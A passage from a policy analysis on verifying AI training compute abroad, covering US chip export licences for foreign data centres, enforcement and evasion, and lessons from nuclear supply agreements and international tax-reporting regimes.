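Suppose the developer in the running example is from Beijing, the data center is in Malaysia, and the cloud company is from Singapore. A complete license file would identify the developer and its parent company, the site, and the number and type of chips. If it also gave the length of the rental, a verifier could calculate the same maximum compute as from the cloud company's bill.

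The file's one advantage over the bill is that the cloud company has to apply for the license before it gives the developer access, so a verifier would know where to look while the scheduler logs still existed. Like the bill, though, the file wouldn't show how much of the compute went into any one model.

The EU's AI Office might never see the license file, because US law generally keeps export license information confidential unless the government decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The EU would have to ask the US government for help, and the US government might prefer not to reveal which Chinese laboratories it had licensed.

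The Bureau of Industry and Security could make the licenses much more useful for checking compute by requiring the cloud company to report each large customer's GPU-hours every quarter and to keep the scheduler logs. US export rules already require companies to keep transaction records for five years, so keeping 90 days of logs for that long would be a small addition.

Export license conditions do not apply to chips that stay in the United States. Tan warned before the rule came out that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones instead. This would run against the policy's aim of keeping Chinese developers away from American chips, but it would help an American verifier, because American courts would have jurisdiction over the meters and the operator. The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau block such rentals too.

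### Does the bureau have the authority?

Before the rule, *Export Law Blog* argued that the bureau can't regulate remote access without a new law. Congress gave the bureau power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, and someone in Beijing who sends a job to a server in Johor receives none of these.

The rule partly avoids this objection by licensing the chip's shipment or change of use rather than the customer's access. The Wiley alert concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. The approach works well for new chips, but less well for a data center that got its chips and its Chinese customer years ago, because there is no new shipment or change of use to license. That may be why the rule includes a threat of future export restrictions for those operators.

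The legality of the earlier deals is also disputed. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about past data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. The cloud companies can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which the industry relied on for many years. The bureau can cite its 2025 warning about military uses, but that warning doesn't make every rental to a Chinese company illegal.

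Verifiers have a practical reason to want this settled, because an operator that thinks its old scheduler logs could become evidence against it will be reluctant to share them and may delete them as soon as it lawfully can. The bureau could promise not to penalize past rentals that operators disclose in full. This would probably produce more records than threats would, though some people would see it as rewarding companies that undermined US policy.

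Courts may not settle the question soon. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency actions, so the first serious legal challenge may come only after the bureau penalizes a company.

### Enforcement and evasion

*Export Law Blog* also asked how the bureau would know that a Chinese company was using a data center abroad. Tan reports that, according to the US Government Accountability Office, the bureau is already short of resources for checking physical exports. Much of the checking will therefore fall to cloud companies, which have a financial interest in not discovering that a valuable customer has a Chinese parent company.

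A higher threshold would help the bureau concentrate on the largest training runs. At 40% utilization, it takes about 3,250 H100s to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, more than four times the number that triggers the rule. Tan suggested reviewing only clusters big enough to train frontier models. But a higher threshold would make it easier to split a run among sites below the threshold, since the developer in the running example would need seven sites instead of 27. The lower threshold seems better for customer checks, as long as the bureau examines the large clusters first.

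Customers can also use shell companies to hide their identity, and the rule applies to a supplier only if it has "knowledge" of the real customer. Outside evidence can give the bureau a reason to question cloud companies, for example if a released model carries traces of Blackwell chips and no license covers its developer.

### Retaliation and Chinese chips

On November 17, China's Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures, EconoTimes reports. After the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths. Tan notes that China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the American defense industry needs. Both governments later suspended their measures, so retaliation could lead the US to drop the rule before it has produced many records.

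China could also use its 2026 decree on foreign investigations against the customer checks. If the Chinese government declared the US ownership checks improper, a Singapore cloud company with business in China could face penalties there for carrying out checks that the US government requires.

Data centers might also switch to Chinese chips, which would do lasting damage to this method of verification. US license conditions wouldn't apply to a Malaysian cluster that contained only Huawei chips, if Huawei made them without American technology that the law covers. Tan says China has a severe shortage of chips for export for now. The shortage gives the United States some time, but strict license conditions give Malaysian companies a reason to buy Chinese chips once they can.

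The United States may also lose intelligence if Chinese developers move their training back to China. The bureau could learn more about Chinese training runs than it does now if it approves some rentals and requires reports, but it will receive very few reports if it refuses nearly all of them.

### Sovereignty

Host countries can object that the rule regulates their companies without their consent. A defender could answer that nobody has to buy American chips and that a seller may set terms. That answer is fair for new orders, but weaker for a Malaysian company that bought its chips under the old rules and now needs permission to choose its customers. The country licenses also favor American competitors in the same country, whose shipments only need to be reported, while a local company needs a license for every new delivery.

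The rule could also penalize countries that tolerate evasion, through import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under US export controls. Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to the affected companies and US authorities, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026).

Malaysia or Singapore could ask for copies of the reports in return for helping to enforce the rule. The US would get help from local officials who can enter the buildings and count the chips. The host government would learn who was using the country's electricity, and might be more willing to share that information with other regulators if it had collected some of it itself.

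## What nuclear supply agreements offer as a model

A US chip license binds companies, and the host government may have had no say in its terms. For reactors and reactor fuel, the United States also requires the buyer's government to sign an agreement before any major export, and some of the supplier's rights last as long as the material does. If country B signed a similar agreement for AI chips, it could less easily call the checks an intrusion, and it would itself be obliged to help with them.

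### What the buyer's government signs

These agreements get their name from Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The president must determine in writing that an agreement won't put US security at unreasonable risk, and send Congress an assessment of whether the agreement could help spread nuclear weapons. After 90 days, not counting long recesses, a standard agreement can take effect unless Congress has passed a law to stop it, as Kerr and Nikitin (2026) explain in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*. The agreement makes trade possible, but the exporter still needs a license for each shipment, and the buyer's government confirms in writing before each transfer that the agreement will cover it.

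The law requires nine terms. A buyer without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) apply safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting checks, to all its peaceful nuclear activities. It can't use American material or equipment for explosives or any other military purpose, and it must guard the material. It needs US consent before passing the material to anyone else, storing plutonium or highly enriched uranium, enriching uranium (which can turn it into bomb material), or reprocessing used fuel (which separates out the plutonium). If the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards, the United States can demand the material and equipment back.

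These rights also cover plutonium that forms in American fuel or in an American reactor, which is subject to the same controls as the fuel itself. Safeguards continue for as long as the buyer has the material, even if the agreement ends, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office.

Many agreements also require the two governments to arrange equivalent safeguards if the IAEA stops inspecting. Under some agreements, American officials can then do the inspecting themselves.

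Several countries that host foreign AI developers have already accepted such terms for nuclear trade. Japan, Australia, Indonesia and the UAE have agreements in force. Singapore's took effect in December 2024 and Thailand's in July 2025. Malaysia isn't on Kerr and Nikitin's list.

### How governments track the material

Officials use bookkeeping to track which governments have rights over a batch of uranium, because nobody can tell by looking at it. Each batch carries an "obligation" to every country whose agreement covers it. GAO's *Nuclear Material* (2016) gives the example of uranium mined in Australia and processed in plants that use Canadian, European and Japanese technology. When it reaches an American reactor, it may carry obligations to Australia, Canada, Japan and Euratom, the EU's nuclear community.

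A country's balance rises with receipts and falls with shipments. Once a year, some pairs of governments compare their totals. Here is an invented example for a country that buys American fuel:

| US-obligated low-enriched uranium | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Balance on January 1 | 40,000 |
| Received from the United States | + 12,000 |
| Sent to a third country with US consent | − 5,000 |
| Used up in reactors | − 1,200 |
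| Expected balance on December 31 | 45,800 |
| Balance the partner reports | 45,300 |
| Difference to explain | 500 |

The missing 500 kg could reflect a late shipping form, a measurement error or a real loss, so the two governments check the individual transactions to find out which. The reactors would also have produced roughly 200 kg of plutonium, which goes into a separate account.

Plants can swap obligations on uranium without moving the uranium itself. If one plant has 1,000 kg of obligated uranium and another has 1,000 kg without obligations, they can transfer the obligations on 400 kg to the second plant's uranium and save the cost of shipping. GAO counted 817 such swaps in the United States between October 2003 and November 2015. Some plants had swapped away more than they held and carried negative balances for long periods, and GAO warned that this could put the United States in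 breach of its agreements.

### Four countries, four outcomes

The UAE accepted the strictest terms. In its 2009 agreement with the US, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. Before the US would license exports, the UAE also had to bring into force the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites. If the UAE breaks the enrichment ban, the US can end cooperation and demand its material back. The UAE has since built four South Korean reactors and has not built an enrichment plant. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit because inspectors only have to check whether an enrichment plant exists, not measure its output.

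Other countries have been less willing to accept the ban. The Obama administration decided in 2013 not to require it everywhere, and in its 2014 agreement, Vietnam stated only that it intended to buy its fuel abroad.

Saudi Arabia held out for more than a decade and got much looser terms. Its agreement with the United States, which they finished signing on July 22, 2026, allows enrichment if both sides agree in writing after a two-year study, and it doesn't require the Additional Protocol. A separate safeguards agreement lets the IAEA inspect with 24 hours' notice, but only at sites of US–Saudi cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). A chip agreement could easily have the same gap. Inspectors might be allowed to count every H100 in one building but not to enter a building full of Huawei chips next door.

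President Trump sent the Saudi agreement to Congress in August. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (December 3, 2026), AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, expected the agreement to enter into force later that month. The next Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, could still obstruct it. Trump has also insisted that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel, but this condition isn't in the agreement.

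The United States could not use its fuel supply to make India accept wider inspections. Under a 1963 agreement, it promised to fuel two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, for 30 years. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and called the test peaceful. Congress responded in 1978 by requiring buyers, including existing customers, to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities, and India refused. President Carter approved one more fuel shipment in 1980, and the Senate let it through by two votes. India argued that the United States was breaking its promise to supply the fuel.

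In 1982 the US and India agreed that France would replace the US as Tarapur's fuel supplier. China and then Russia supplied the fuel after the original US-India agreement expired in 1993. Inspections continued because France insisted on them and India later renewed them with the IAEA. The US withheld consent for India to reprocess the used fuel, so it piled up at the site. The 2008 US-India agreement allowed reprocessing, but only in a new plant under IAEA safeguards.

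From 1978, the US used separate arrangements to approve Japanese shipments of used fuel to Europe for reprocessing. The 1988 agreement replaced these with advance consent for 30 years, and it now continues until one side ends it. This let Japan plan its fuel supply, but the US gave up most of its later chances to object. Japan now owns about 45 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France.

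### What auditors found

The United States has kept poor track of the nuclear material it exported. In 1992 Congress asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission where the country's exported highly enriched uranium was. Within the 90 days allowed, officials verified the location of 1,160 kg out of an estimated 17,500 kg, or less than 7%. Their figures matched the foreign partner's in 22 cases and differed in six, and in eight the partner didn't answer in time. Most of the remaining uranium was probably where it should have been, but nobody finished checking for years.

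GAO found in 2011 that nearly all the agreements let the US ask for inventories, but that officials compared inventories with only five partners each year. Euratom's annual report covered 27 countries in one page, while Japan's ran to 69 pages. The IAEA couldn't provide the missing information because its inspectors don't record which country's obligations apply to a batch of material, and they normally keep their findings confidential.

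The agreements also gave American officials no right to visit sites and check their security. Partners allowed 55 visits between 1994 and 2010, and about half the sites visited met international guidelines. As of 2015, US teams had gone more than 20 years without visiting 11 foreign sites that held over 3,500 kg of American highly enriched uranium (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015, *Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material*).

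Some of this has improved. The Energy Department completed a first inventory of the uranium in 2013 and had started on the plutonium by 2017. But the State Department rejected GAO's advice to negotiate access rights because it didn't believe partners would agree, as GAO recorded when it closed the recommendation.

Australia shows that a supplier can keep track of its uranium abroad. It compares inventories with every partner each year and reports to its parliament on where the uranium is. A chip agreement should therefore set dates for reports, because a government that only has the right to request them may rarely do so.

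### The same rights applied to chips

| Nuclear right | Counterpart for chips | What it would add in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Country B reports serial numbers and sites every year | Confirms that the 20,000 H100s exist |
| Consent to retransfer | Approval before a resale or a large new tenant | Identifies the developer before training starts |
| Consent to enrichment or reprocessing | Approval or notice before a large training run | Gives the planned compute while logs can still be saved |
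| Safeguards and fallback inspections | Access to scheduler logs, meters and machines | Tests the 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP figure |
| Return after a breach | Return or shutdown of the chips, and no new ones | Gives country B a reason to cooperate |

Chips are easier to track than uranium in one way, since each has a serial number. Nobody needs to swap labels, and a failed chip can come off the list when it goes back to the manufacturer.

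The inventory would also require country B to set up an office to track where the large clusters are, which would give foreign inspectors a local counterpart.

The right over products may be the most useful one to copy, because verifiers mainly want to know about the model. A chip agreement could require developers to report the total compute used for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP on the supplier's chips, including any training done elsewhere. This would be much less intrusive than requiring US consent before a developer released or sold the model, but it would still depend on the developer's records.

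Advance consent like Japan's could reduce delays. The supplier could approve ordinary tenants for several years at a time, as long as it kept receiving reports, and review only new customers or unusually large runs. A site could also accept a ban like the UAE's, agreeing to serve finished models and never train large ones. A verifier would then only need to detect training, not measure it.

Researchers have proposed several of these pieces. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) comes closest to the nuclear bargain. Named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology, it proposes that the US and its allies share the benefits of AI, regulate its dangerous uses and coordinate export controls. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international body that would certify countries' AI rules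 and whose members could refuse to sell chips to countries that failed certification.

Other proposals are technical. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested tracking who owns each chip and having chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors could then compare a sample of the snapshots with the developer's training records. James Petrie (2024) described firmware that would stop a chip from working unless its owner kept renewing a license, so the supplier could shut chips down without collecting them.

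Governments have adopted fewer of these terms. The November 2026 export rule has a form of retransfer consent for certain Chinese customers, and the US approvals for G42 and Humain in the Gulf require reports. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the companies also signed a binding security agreement that they had worked out with the US and UAE governments. The public terms of these deals do not include annual inventory comparisons between governments, inspections by foreign officials or a right to take chips back.

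### How well the comparison holds

Inspectors can weigh plutonium years after a reactor produced it, but computing leaves no such material behind. The nearest substitute is an account of how chip time was used. Over a full year, the 20,000 chips in the running example supply 175.2 million GPU-hours. Suppose the operator declares 43.2 million for the training run, 110 million for serving users, and 12 million when chips were idle or under repair. That leaves 10 million hours, or about 6% of the total, unexplained. At 40% utilization, those hours would provide about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train an undeclared model above the EU threshold.

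Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at large reprocessing plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors compensate with cameras, seals and visits, and frequent checks of scheduler logs could partly serve the same purpose for chips. However, inspectors may eventually find missing plutonium because it still exists somewhere, while nobody can recover missing GPU-hours if the operator deletes the logs.

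Taking the chips back after a breach would not undo a training run. The supplier's right of return in nuclear agreements covers plutonium as well as fuel, but a developer can copy a model's weights to another country in hours. Taking back the chips or shutting them down would mainly punish the operator and prevent the next run.

Chips also lose their value far faster than nuclear material. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while Nvidia has released two newer generations since the H100 went on sale in 2022. A right to take back five-year-old chips is therefore a weak threat. But the rights wouldn't need to last long, and a cloud company that needs new chips every few years has a continuing reason to report properly. If a chip agreement took as long to negotiate as the Saudi one, several generations of chips would come out before it was signed, so the text should define the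 chips it covers by computing power rather than by name.

The lack of an inspectorate is a bigger obstacle. Section 123 agreements rely heavily on the IAEA, and no equivalent body has inspectors who can enter data centers. But the first American nuclear agreements date from 1955, two years before the IAEA existed. American officials carried out the early inspections and began handing them over to the agency in the 1960s. Chip inspections could start the same way, though Malaysia might not want American officials in its data centers. Argentina and Brazil set another precedent by creating a joint system to account for each other's nuclear material. Malaysia and Singapore could likewise inspect each other's clusters and send the results to the supplier.

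Any partner would probably want equal treatment. Nuclear agreements are generally reciprocal, and US officials told GAO that they avoided more detailed accounting partly because they would have had to provide the same detail about foreign material in American plants. Country B could likewise ask to see records from American data centers, and US developers would resist that request.

Rival suppliers make every condition harder to enforce. Supporters of the Saudi agreement argued that Russia or China would otherwise sell Saudi Arabia the technology with fewer safeguards, and the same argument applies to Huawei's chips. The Arms Control Association replies that neither country has sold the Saudis enrichment technology and that both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member countries have agreed on common export conditions. Those conditions aren't binding, but they make a buyer less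 likely to escape inspections by changing suppliers.

Tarapur supports both sides of this argument. India found other suppliers, but the inspections continued because the first replacement kept the same condition. Chip exporters have no comparable group that includes China. The US could ask for inspections while China is still short of chips to export. If the US waits until Huawei can fill large orders, it may have to settle for terms closer to Saudi Arabia's than to the UAE's.

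The rights in such an agreement would belong to the supplier, so the EU would have to negotiate access for its AI Office or find a way to become a supplier itself. If governments labeled chips the way they label uranium, an H100 could carry an obligation to the Netherlands as well as the United States, because making it requires machines from the Dutch company ASML. The Dutch government could then ask country B for usage records and pass them to the AI Office. But it would first have to attach that condition to ASML's sales to chipmakers in Taiwan, which Taiwan and the United States would probably not welcome.

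## What international tax reporting offers as a model

Tax authorities get many of the facts they need about foreign subsidiaries and bank accounts from annual reports that governments send one another automatically. Nuclear agreements, by contrast, rely on inspectors who can enter a plant. A reporting system like the one for taxes would avoid the most sensitive step in checking training compute, which is letting foreign officials into the data center in country B.

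Two tax reporting systems are old enough for researchers to have measured their effects. Under country-by-country reporting, multinational companies report on themselves, while under automatic exchange of account information, banks report on their customers. The evidence that automatic exchange works is much stronger.

### One table for a whole company

A tax authority normally sees only the accounts of companies in its own territory, so it can't easily tell whether a multinational group has moved its profits to a tax haven. Country-by-country reporting gives it figures for the whole group. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published the rules in 2015, and Nomura (2024) reproduces them in a submission to the Australian Treasury.

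A multinational group has to report if its revenue in the previous year was at least €750 million. The OECD expected this threshold to exempt 85–90% of multinational groups while covering about 90% of corporate revenue. A reporting group fills in one row per country with its revenue, profit, taxes, capital, employees and tangible assets there, and lists every company in the group. The parent company files the report with its own tax authority within 12 months of the end of the financial year. Within another three months, that authority sends copies to participating countries where the group has a company or a taxable branch.

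A local subsidiary can be made to file the report in its own country in three cases:

- The parent's country doesn't require the report.
- The two countries have a tax treaty or similar agreement but haven't arranged to exchange these reports.
- The parent's country persistently fails to send them.

If the parent files at home and the two countries have no tax agreement at all, the OECD's model law doesn't allow local filing. Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, argues that the OECD designed these limits partly to keep the reports from developing countries, and advised governments to demand the report from a local subsidiary whenever it fails to arrive, whatever the reason.

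Officials can use the report to decide which companies to investigate, but they can't calculate a tax bill from it. The company doesn't have to reconcile its figures with its published accounts.

More than 120 jurisdictions require country-by-country reports, according to the OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country-by-country reporting* (2025). The United States, which is one of them, had 53 working agreements to exchange them in July 2026, according to Orbitax's *U.S. IRS Reviews CbC Report Exchange Status with No Changes* (2026).

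### Banks that report their customers

Before 2014, a tax authority that wanted information about a foreign bank account generally had to ask for it and explain why it suspected the owner. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026) describes how automatic reports replaced much of this procedure.

The United States moved first with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010, which requires foreign banks to find their American customers and report the accounts to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Congress had no direct authority over foreign banks, so it used their American investments as leverage. Few international banks could afford to refuse, because they would lose 30% of the dividends, interest and similar payments they received from the United States, even if most of their customers were not American.

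Secrecy or privacy laws at home also barred many banks from making such reports, just as blocking statutes can stop a cloud company from sharing its logs. Governments dealt with this by signing agreements with the United States. Under most of them, a bank reports to its own tax authority, which forwards the data to the IRS.

In 2014 the OECD and the G20 group of large economies agreed on the Common Reporting Standard, a multilateral version of the US law FATCA. A bank identifies customers who are tax residents of another country and, for some companies, the people who own them. Once a year it reports balances, interest, dividends and sale proceeds to its own tax authority, which passes them to the customer's home country. By late 2025, 116 jurisdictions had started exchanging this data (OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances*). The United States hasn't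 joined. It receives data on Americans through FATCA and sends much less in return.

### What happened to offshore money

The best evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers using data from the tax administration estimated that automatic exchange closed about 70% of the offshore tax gap, the tax Danes had avoided by hiding money abroad. The *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* from the EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated that offshore evasion worldwide had fallen by a factor of about three in ten years. That figure is less certain because the Observatory based its scenarios on the Danish case. Parrinello, who summarizes the Observatory's research, cautions that other countries may not do as well.

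Studies of bank deposits found smaller effects. PAM Insight's *Offshore bank deposits plunge* reports an OECD finding that deposits in more than 40 financial centers had fallen by a third from a peak of $1.6 trillion. The OECD credited automatic exchange with about two-thirds of the fall. *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) compared deposits before and after countries adopted the standard and estimated a drop of about 11.5% in tax havens. It also found signs that the United States had become a more attractive place to hide money.

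Total offshore wealth, which includes shares and bonds as well as deposits, didn't shrink. Most owners left their money abroad, but tax authorities could now see more of it. A similar result for compute would be good, because developers could keep training in country B as long as the records reached a verifier.

Parrinello cites a 2023 study by Alstadsæter and colleagues, which found that people brought home up to 73% more money from tax havens that enforced the reporting standard strictly. The study found no response in havens that enforced it weakly.

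People also found ways around the reports. About 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British real estate, which the standard didn't cover. Some people bought citizenship in another country so that banks would report them to the wrong government.

Companies are the largest remaining problem. *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2025) uses data collected from 16 countries. Companies and other legal entities held only 3% of the reported accounts but 48% of the money. Tax authorities could match 82–96% of individuals' accounts to a taxpayer, but Denmark and Britain could identify the true owners of only about 60% of the companies that mainly hold investments.

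### Weaker results for country-by-country reporting

Researchers have tested country-by-country reporting by comparing groups on either side of the €750 million threshold. *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?* (Joshi, 2020) found that effective tax rates rose by one to two percentage points in groups that had to report, but found only limited evidence that these groups shifted less profit to low-tax countries. *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure* (De Simone and Olbert, 2022) found that affected groups spent more on staff and equipment in European countries with favorable tax regimes. Some companies may therefore have moved operations to where they reported profits, instead of moving the profits back.

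The *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* is more pessimistic. It finds that profit shifting has risen sharply since the OECD began its wider campaign against the practice. The campaign had many parts, so the finding doesn't test country-by-country reporting alone.

The two systems probably differ because a bank's report comes from someone other than the taxpayer. Similarly, the IRS estimates that Americans fail to report about 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but about 55% of income with little or no third-party reporting. A compute table that only developers filled in would probably resemble country-by-country reporting, so cloud companies would have to file returns as well.

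### The compute version

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply either tax system to training compute. The closest is Egan and Heim's plan for bank-style customer checks, which doesn't include an annual table or an automatic exchange between governments.

Suppose the developer in the running example also owns 4,000 H100s at home for small experiments, and rents 3,000 in Ireland all year to serve its users. Its annual table could look like this:

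| Country | Chips owned | Chips rented | GPU-hours | Training FLOP | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 0 | 35.0 million | 0 | None |
| B | 0 | 20,000 | 43.2 million | 6.2 × 10^25 | Company from C |
| Ireland | 0 | 3,000 | 26.3 million | 0 | Irish company |
| Total | 4,000 | 23,000 | 104.5 million | 6.2 × 10^25 | |

A second list would name each large model, the type of chip, the site and the dates of training.

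Revenue is a poor filing threshold for AI developers, because a startup can raise billions and train a large model before it sells anything. A better threshold is 1.4 million H100-hours, or the equivalent on other chips, used across the whole corporate group in any 12 months. This is the minimum chip time needed to reach 10^25 FLOP. A developer could stay below the threshold by spreading a run over several years, but at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about five years.

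**Receiving authority.** The ultimate parent would file with an agency in its own country, perhaps the one that handles AI safety or export controls. The tax rule for sending copies would need to change, because it covers only countries where the group has a company or a taxable branch, and a developer that only rents chips in country B may have neither there. Country A should instead send the table to every country where the chips were located and every market where the group sells the model. Country B and the EU's AI Office would then receive it.

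If country A had no reporting law, or didn't send the table, the EU could require the developer's European subsidiary or authorized representative to file. The EU already does something similar in tax. Its public country-by-country reporting rules apply to groups from outside the EU that have a large enough subsidiary or branch there, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026). Country B might have to get the figures from the cloud company or the owner of the data center building.

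The cloud company would file its own return in country C, listing each large customer, the customer's ultimate parent, the site, the chips and the GPU-hours. Country C would send the return to the same governments that receive the developer's table, so that they could match the two.

### Catching a false figure

Suppose the developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP and 6.3 million GPU-hours in country B, but the cloud company's return lists 43.2 million GPU-hours. At 40% utilization, the 36.9 million hours missing from the developer's report would be enough for about 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office would therefore know whom to question and roughly how much compute to ask about.

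A more careful developer would report all 43.2 million hours and attribute most of them to other work, so the two returns would match. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model takes two to four times as much compute as the final training run. Here the ratio would be about seven, which might still look odd. As with a cloud bill, the AI Office would need job records to settle the question.

Matching also fails if the cloud company isn't really independent. *When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) analyzes leaked account data from a bank on the Isle of Man. For 81% of the money belonging to residents of participating countries, the rules let the bank leave the reporting to smaller firms, such as funds and trust companies. Customers controlled some of these firms and so were in effect reporting on themselves. Megaspeed, which Alibaba reportedly finances, could create the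 same problem for compute.

Parrinello recommends making banks report all the accounts they hold. For compute, chip sellers could also file returns, listing serial numbers and delivery addresses. This would also help when a developer puts its own machines in a rented building, where there is no cloud company to report the hours. Verifiers could use the seller's return to confirm how many chips the developer had, but not what it did with them.

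Resellers and shell companies would also need to file returns. Datasection's return would name NauNau, the Tokyo intermediary, and the AI Office couldn't connect the reported hours to Tencent unless NauNau filed too. Every return should also identify companies by a standard code. Tax officials learned this from FATCA, when many bank reports arrived without a valid taxpayer number. In 2018 the US Treasury's tax inspector general found that the IRS had spent nearly $380 million on the law and still wasn't ready to enforce it.

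Exempting customers who say they aren't training would be a mistake. Under the Common Reporting Standard, banks don't have to report the owners of "active" companies, which do real business rather than hold investments. The customer declares which kind it is, and the bank is supposed to check. In countries with little oversight, companies that only hold money can pass as active. A developer could similarly describe a training cluster as one that answers users' questions.

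### A report that arrives two years late

If the developer trains from January 1 to March 31, 2027, and its financial year ends in December, the tax deadlines would give it until the end of 2028 to file. The AI Office would receive the table by March 31, 2029, two years after training ended, and by then the scheduler logs might have been gone for well over a year.

The unfinished American proposal of 2024 would have required much faster reporting. According to ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, cloud companies would have had to file their reports within 15 days. Lawfare describes the reports as including the expected compute and the planned start and end dates. Egan and Heim suggested automatic warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of a threshold. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a cloud company that assumed 40% utilization would send these warnings on the eighth and twelfth days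 of the running example.

The two kinds of report would work well together. A quick notice would prompt the cloud company to keep its logs, and the annual table would let governments compare totals across providers and find runs that nobody had announced. Tax authorities can rely on the annual table alone because companies have to keep their accounts for years.

### Keeping the figures secret

Thousands of multinational groups file country-by-country reports, so governments can publish totals that reveal little about any one group. Published compute totals wouldn't offer the same protection. If a country had only two large developers and published their combined GPU-hours, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

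Governments could withhold such totals or publish them years later, but they would still have to trust each other with the individual tables. The OECD lets countries receive tax reports only if they have confidentiality safeguards, and a compute reporting system would need safeguards at least as strong.

A compute reporting system would also need to limit how governments use the reports. Tax authorities promise to use the tax reports only to assess tax risks and compile statistics. If the US could use compute tables to enforce its export controls, a Beijing laboratory would have a strong reason not to file an honest one, and Malaysia would have a reason not to send it. But American officials would probably find it hard to promise to ignore evidence of a chip export violation.

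### Why country B would join

Governments gain revenue by exchanging tax information. Since 2009, members of the OECD's tax forum have identified €135 billion in extra revenue, including €48 billion for developing countries (Regfollower (2026)). A compute table would bring country B no revenue and might cost it some. Tan expects that host countries would lose revenue and relationships under American customer checks on foreign data centers, and foreign reporting rules could have a similar effect.

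Reciprocity isn't much of an incentive either. Denmark sends data on foreigners' accounts because it wants data on Danes' accounts abroad, but country B may have no developers training abroad. It would learn who was using the chips on its territory, which could help it plan its power supply, but that may not be worth the risk of losing customers to a neighbor that required less reporting.

Governments could follow FATCA's example and put pressure on the companies instead. The United States could refuse new chips to cloud companies that didn't file returns. With new legislation, the EU could presume that every chip rented from a non-filing provider had run at full speed on one model. A developer that had used 5 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization would then be presumed to have used 1.25 × 10^25, and would face the systemic-risk rules unless it could prove otherwise. Developers would therefore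 have a good reason to choose providers that filed.

The system would need far fewer members than the tax system does, because only a few dozen countries have clusters of this size. But each absence would matter more, and that of the United States could do the most damage. The United States exchanges country-by-country reports, which American parent companies file at home, but it has not joined the standard that would require its banks to report foreign customers in full. If it took the same approach to compute, the AI Office would receive American developers' own tables without the American cloud companies' returns to check them against.
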